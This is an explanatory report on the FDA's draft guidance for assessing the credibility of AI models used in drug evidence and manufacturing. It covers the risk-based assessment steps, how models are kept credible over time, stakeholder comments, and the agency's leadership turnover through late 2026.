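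Step 7 is to decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If either the sponsor or the FDA finds it inadequate, the sponsor has five options.

1. Add other kinds of evidence, which lowers the model's influence.
2. Assess the model more rigorously, or add development data.
3. Put controls in place to reduce the risk.
4. Change the modeling approach.
5. Treat the model as inadequate for this context of use, and reject or revise that use.

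Adding evidence could change Drug A's rating considerably. If every participant also had a blood test a few hours after the dose, and nobody went home unless both the test and the model indicated low risk, the model's influence would fall because its output alone would no longer be enough to send someone home. If the blood test caught four of the five people the weaker model missed, only one of them would go home.

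The decision consequence would stay high, because a person wrongly sent home could still die. The FDA tells sponsors to rate the consequence from the question of interest, regardless of how they use the model. If the extra test reduced the model's influence to low, Drug A would have the same two ratings as Drug B and therefore a medium model risk.

Additional evidence reduces the model's influence only if it actually affects the decision. A doctor who approves whatever the model recommends hardly reduces that influence. The drug industry's trade group, PhRMA, later asked the FDA to clarify how having a human in the loop affects the risk rating, according to Baser.

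For Drug A, testing the model on more cases would narrow the confidence interval but not improve the model, while more development data might improve it. To control the risk, the sponsor could give people at home a monitor that alerts a nearby hospital. Or it could revise the context of use by keeping everyone in the clinic and using the model only to decide whom the staff should watch most closely.

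### Keeping a model credible over time

The FDA's advice on maintenance applies only to models that stay in use, and its main example is manufacturing. Drug B's camera system might measure volumes incorrectly after a change of glass or lighting. Some models also adapt by themselves as new data arrive, so the manufacturer has to watch for unintended changes.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers continually monitor each model's performance, with more oversight for riskier models. A manufacturer should plan which measures it will track, how often it will check them and what result will trigger a new test. It keeps the detailed plan in the factory's quality system and puts a summary in the marketing application if the model is specific to that product or process. After a significant change, it may have to retrain the model and repeat parts of the credibility assessment. If the change affects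 performance, the manufacturer should report it to the FDA under existing rules.

Companies can also agree with the FDA on how to handle future changes, including which ones they can make without a prior submission. These agreements resemble the change plans that the agency accepts for device software.

Drug B's manufacturer can detect drift much more easily than the hospitals Califf worried about, because it measures the true volume of some vials in every batch and can compare those measurements with the AI's readings.

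### Talking to the FDA early

The FDA "strongly encourages" sponsors to discuss the model risk and the assessment plan with the agency before they carry out the plan. At a minimum, the sponsor should bring its question of interest, context of use, risk rating and proposed tests, and it can add detail after hearing the agency's response. Early discussion partly makes up for the lack of fixed thresholds. Rating a model takes judgment, and a sponsor that rates its model as medium-risk could otherwise learn only after an expensive trial that reviewers consider it high-risk.

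A sponsor with a particular drug in development can request a formal meeting, even before it applies to begin human trials. The FDA also lists specialist programs for subjects such as new trial designs, manufacturing technology and real-world evidence. A company that wants the agency to qualify an AI tool for use across many drugs can go through the biomarker program, as the developers of the liver biopsy readings did.

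Safety monitoring after approval is an exception. Companies generally keep documents on their monitoring procedures and show them to the FDA on request, so they may complete all seven steps without consulting the agency first. The FDA has a program for discussing AI in this area, but companies cannot use it to get advice on complying with the safety rules. The agency asked in its Federal Register notice whether it should write separate guidance on this monitoring and whether sponsors had enough ways to consult it about AI.

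## Where companies, former officials and later FDA leaders agree and differ

The FDA invited comments on the draft until April 7, 2025, and kept accepting them afterward. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Navigating FDA’s 2025 AI Guidance* (2025), a law firm's podcast transcript, puts the total at 113 by late August. The comments came from individuals, startups, large drug companies, trade groups, and organizations of patients and doctors. The trade groups mostly liked the draft's central idea, that a riskier model needs more evidence, but wanted the FDA to explain how to apply it.

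When the FDA asked about safety monitoring, CHPA (2025), which represents makers of over-the-counter medicines, said the agency should write separate guidance on AI used after a product goes on sale.

### Flexible principles or specific instructions

Tala Fakhouri helped write the draft and was CDER's contact for questions about it. She left the FDA in the summer of 2025 and now advises drug companies on AI at Parexel. In July 2026 she told STAT that the FDA meant the guidance to be flexible and deliberately did not give sponsors exact steps for showing that a model is credible. But companies read it in the most conservative way possible to avoid risk, according to *A former AI regulator, now in industry* (Trang, 2026).

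There is a good case for flexibility. A test that suits a model for sending trial participants home would not suit one that checks vials. Kyle Dolinsky, a lawyer at Troutman Pepper Locke, points out that a useful example has to be specific, so it leaves out many other situations. Detailed instructions could also go out of date quickly. Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that even the fastest guidance would probably take a year, which is "very slow" for AI.

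The argument for specific instructions is that companies do a lot of unnecessary work without them. Fakhouri says that since moving to industry she has understood why companies need more detail, and she blames both companies and the FDA for the problem.

Old software guidance is part of the problem. Suppose a company uses Anthropic's model Claude to translate its code from one programming language to another. Under FDA guidance last updated in 2002, the company should validate the software by showing that it works in a repeatable way. Companies used to keep a screenshot of every click for inspectors. Claude can respond differently to the same request, so this method doesn't suit it. Fakhouri called using the method "insane", but companies' legal teams often recommend it as a precaution. Running the old and new code on the same data and comparing the results would make more sense.

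The FDA's device center has moved to a risk-based approach called computer software assurance, but the drug and biologics centers had not done so when Fakhouri spoke. By mid-July, CDER had added guidance on the subject to its plans for the year. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that the guidance would cover AI systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations.

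Fakhouri also blames companies' caution on fear of inspections. She worked on guidance telling companies to concentrate on the data that matter most to a trial, such as a biomarker of cancer progression, and not to check a patient's home address just as carefully. She sees companies taking a more conservative approach because FDA inspectors don't always follow the agency's guidance. Companies have less reason to worry about the AI draft, because the FDA lists its inspections office among the issuers on the title page, and Fakhouri said that inspectors helped develop the policy and received training on it.

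Some FDA divisions are also warier than others of new digital technology in trials, even when it carries no extra risk. The policy office in CDER's Office of New Drugs was responsible for making sure everyone heard about new guidance and applied it, but the agency eliminated the office in the 2025 job cuts. Fakhouri expects inexperienced replacements to be more cautious than the people who left. The FDA Group, a consultancy, reported in 2026 that CDER had just had its first quarter of net hiring since the end of 2024, gaining 26 employees. CDER and CBER were still each down about 50 for the fiscal year, after much larger losses the year before.

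Fakhouri wants the FDA to publish more use cases showing how it expects companies to validate AI tools. She bases her account on what she has seen in industry, and her job is to advise companies on this problem. The FDA did not respond to STAT's request for comment. Comments on the draft support her main point, since requests for more examples were one of the most common themes.

ACRO (2025), the association of companies that run clinical trials for drug makers, had asked for much the same thing in a letter to Fakhouri while she was still at the FDA. It praised the flexible approach but asked for anonymized cases from real submissions, including failed models, and for cases on rating risk, keeping a human in the loop and monitoring models in use. CHPA suggested a decision tree with examples of low-, medium- and high-risk models.

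The American Society of Hematology (2025), which represents specialists in blood diseases, was harsher about the risk rating. It called the step underdeveloped and "not actionable in its current form", said the FDA had defined model influence and decision consequence poorly, and asked who decides the rating. It feared that interested parties could manipulate such a subjective process. This worry is reasonable because the sponsor makes the first rating, gains from a low one, and doesn't have to discuss it with the FDA before testing the model.

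Published cases would help with this, because a sponsor could compare its rating with ones the FDA had accepted or rejected. The agency has hundreds of submissions to draw on, but it would have to protect trade secrets. The bigger difficulty is that companies may treat every published example as a minimum requirement, if Fakhouri is right about how they read guidance. The FDA could reduce that risk by publishing several acceptable ways of testing the same kind of model.

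More detail from the FDA would not always mean more work for companies. ACRO wanted the agency to state that transparency means disclosing a model's data, methods, inputs and outputs, but does not require a sponsor to explain how the model reaches each result. That would leave companies free to use complex models.

### What the guidance should cover

At the December 2025 conference covered by Eglovitch, Fakhouri said the tricky cases lie between the uses the draft excludes, such as drug discovery, and the evidence it covers. In these cases, companies use AI to run trials or make drugs, and the AI may never appear in an application, but FDA inspectors can still examine it. For example, a company might use a program to choose which trial sites its staff should visit to look for errors. If the program overlooked a site with unreliable data, the trial's results could suffer. Fakhouri wanted more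 FDA guidance on these cases.

Companies mostly asked for firmer limits. The drug industry's trade group, PhRMA, agreed with excluding AI that does not affect patient safety, drug quality or study reliability, but wanted the FDA to say outright that such AI is beyond its authority, according to *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025). Such a statement would protect companies more than an exclusion from one guidance document, but a company and an inspector could still disagree about whether a program affects a study's reliability.

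BIO, a biotechnology trade group, wanted the guidance to apply broadly to AI-derived results such as biomarkers and trial endpoints. But it also wanted the FDA to say that sponsors need not submit a credibility plan or report for models with little or no risk. The draft already lets the FDA ask for very little information about some low-risk models, so BIO was asking the agency to promise what it would probably do anyway. Such a promise would make the initial risk rating matter even more.

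Patient groups were more concerned about what the FDA might miss. The National Health Council, whose members include the country's leading patient organizations as well as drug companies, did not want the FDA to oversee discovery tools directly, but it pointed out that AI increasingly influences the choice of biomarkers, drug targets and doses that later appear in submissions. It wanted sponsors to support these choices with reproducible evidence and show that they make biological and chemical sense. This is compatible with the draft, which exempts the search for a molecule but still covers the evidence that the molecule works.

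The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, which had organized the FDA's 2022 expert workshop, asked what kind of risk the agency meant. The draft's examples concern direct harm to patients, but its discussion of scope seemed to cover broader risks, including risks to the information behind a decision. For example, a model that misreads scans after a trial has ended can't hurt the participants, but it could make an ineffective drug look effective and so harm future patients.

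Commenters also complained that the draft didn't adequately address models that companies buy from outside vendors. The company is responsible to the FDA for the model but may not have trained it, may be unable to change it, and may not be allowed to see how it works. Dolinsky said this makes much of what the FDA expects "difficult if not impossible", especially for startups and midsize companies. BIO suggested that the FDA find ways to get the information it needs while protecting vendors' secrets. The FDA already has a similar system for drug ingredients, in which a supplier can file confidential details with the agency and a drug company can refer to them without seeing them.

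CHPA asked the FDA to clarify how much documentation and openness it expects when a company uses a vendor's model, especially for a low-risk purpose. It wanted examples of sufficient disclosure, such as summaries of how the vendor developed and tested the model and what data it used. BIO's idea seems better suited to high-risk models, because a summary might leave out details a reviewer needs.

Many commenters noted that the draft contains no specific advice on generative AI or on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many current products. PhRMA and ACRO pointed out that the draft also does not explain whether to rate models separately or together when a system combines several. For example, if one model reads a scan and a second uses that reading to predict survival, an error in the first can make the prediction wrong. ACRO wanted sponsors to choose which approach to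 use and give their reasons.

### Whether caution costs patients

Scott Gottlieb, FDA commissioner from 2017 to 2019, argued in JAMA Health Forum in February 2025 that the agency's policies could limit AI's value to patients by treating more of the software that advises doctors as medical devices. His criticism concerns tools for clinicians, not the evidence used to evaluate drugs.

A similar argument applies to drug evidence. If companies spend months validating software in ways the FDA never asked for, a useful drug may reach patients later. The FDA has been trying to speed up trials and approvals, and STAT reports that unnecessary material in submissions can hinder that effort. BIO said that a promise to exempt low-risk models would avoid needless delays.

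The National Health Council nevertheless wanted the FDA to be stricter. It asked for explicit performance standards, and for tests on independent data from several trials or observational studies done in different places and at different times. It also wanted sponsors to report how well a model works for different groups of patients, and to keep sending the FDA performance reports after approval. For high-consequence uses such as choosing trial participants, it wanted people to be able to check and override the AI. Like Duke-Margolis, it thought drug labels should give doctors and patients more information about the AI involved.

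The hematologists showed why a loose standard is dangerous in rare diseases. As with Drug A, a model can be accurate and still useless. In their example, a tool that told every new leukemia patient that they did not have acute promyelocytic leukemia would be right over 90% of the time, but it would miss every patient who did. They also warned that a hospital's data can change when it switches genetic testing companies, because the new company may format its results differently.

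But a strict standard could prevent the use of AI in rare diseases. Suppose a sponsor can find only 20 test cases and its model detects 19 of them. The exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 75% to 99.9%, so the model might miss one patient in four or almost none. If the FDA required a much narrower interval, the sponsor might never find enough patients to meet it. The society therefore asked for a section on rare diseases with other ways to establish credibility. It added that simpler, more transparent models may sometimes be better.

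Neither side has shown how large the harm is. Fakhouri gave STAT no figures for delayed trials or drugs, and the National Health Council did not point to a drug that a faulty model had helped onto the market. Fakhouri's examples do suggest that some precautions, such as companies filing screenshots of clicks, make nobody safer. The FDA could discourage these without lowering the standard of evidence for high-risk models.

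### What lasted after Califf

After Califf left, the FDA continued the work on drug evidence with the October 2025 workshop and the ten principles it agreed with the European Medicines Agency in January 2026. The FDA says companies "can consider" the principles, so they add no new requirements. They begin to meet a request from BIO and the National Health Council, which had both asked the agency to work toward common international standards. At an industry meeting in June 2026, officials from both agencies said that closer collaboration was influencing their AI policies, according to RAPS's report *DIA*.

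CDER also planned more specific guidance. *FDA's CDER agenda includes new guidance on digital health technologies* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that CDER added guidance on AI and the quality of drug manufacturing to its agenda in February. This and the software guidance it added in July could answer some of the industry's questions, such as CHPA's question about which changes to a model used in quality control would require the manufacturer to validate it again. However, CDER does not have to publish everything on its agenda.

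Marty Makary, the first FDA commissioner of President Trump's second term, put much of his effort into AI inside the agency. Califf had wanted staff to use AI for repetitive work, and Makary pursued the idea on a much larger scale. He introduced Elsa, a language model for tasks such as writing and summarizing reports, across the FDA. Elsa grew out of an earlier CDER program and draws on a defined set of trusted documents to reduce invented answers. Staff can use it to summarize industry comments on a proposal or compile the history of a drug's submissions. In December 2025 the FDA added AI agents that can plan and carry out multistep tasks.

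The FDA said that more than 70% of its staff used Elsa voluntarily. Nathan Brown, a lawyer at Akin Gump, told the December conference that he didn't know exactly what that figure meant. He had also seen feedback from the agency that made so little sense that he wondered whether a human reviewer had written it. Fakhouri doesn't believe that the FDA uses Elsa to make final decisions, but she wants the agency to tell companies how its reviewers use AI. Her request seems fair, because the FDA asks sponsors to describe their own models in detail.

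Makary resigned on May 12, 2026, and many senior officials also left, including the FDA's first chief AI officer. Turow (2026) explains in *FDA Leadership Upheaval* that Makary had announced many policies through press releases, podcasts and journal articles, which became known as "podium policy". Such policies are easier to reverse because they have not gone through the formal process. Kyle Diamantas, the lawyer who became acting commissioner, confirmed that Makary's informal statements were not official policy. The AI draft was not binding either, but it was in a stronger position because the FDA had published it in the usual way and collected comments on it.

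In late July, Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that FDA policy on companies' use of AI had not changed and that she did not expect it to. She was less sure about the agency's own AI program, because it was no longer clear who was in charge of it.

*HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Diamantas has since submitted his resignation, effective December 4. On November 30 the administration named Sara Brenner, formerly the FDA's second-in-command, to replace him. Two weeks earlier, Trump had withdrawn Heidi Overton's nomination as permanent commissioner. Acting heads can typically serve for only 210 days, and Democrats will take control of the Senate in January, according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026). The FDA could therefore have a series of temporary leaders until the end of Trump's term.

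The FDA's switch from "AI" to "super intelligence" in November 2026 applies to its policy documents too, according to RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as ‘super intelligence’ going forward*. No final version of the draft guidance had appeared by early December, almost two years after the draft was released.
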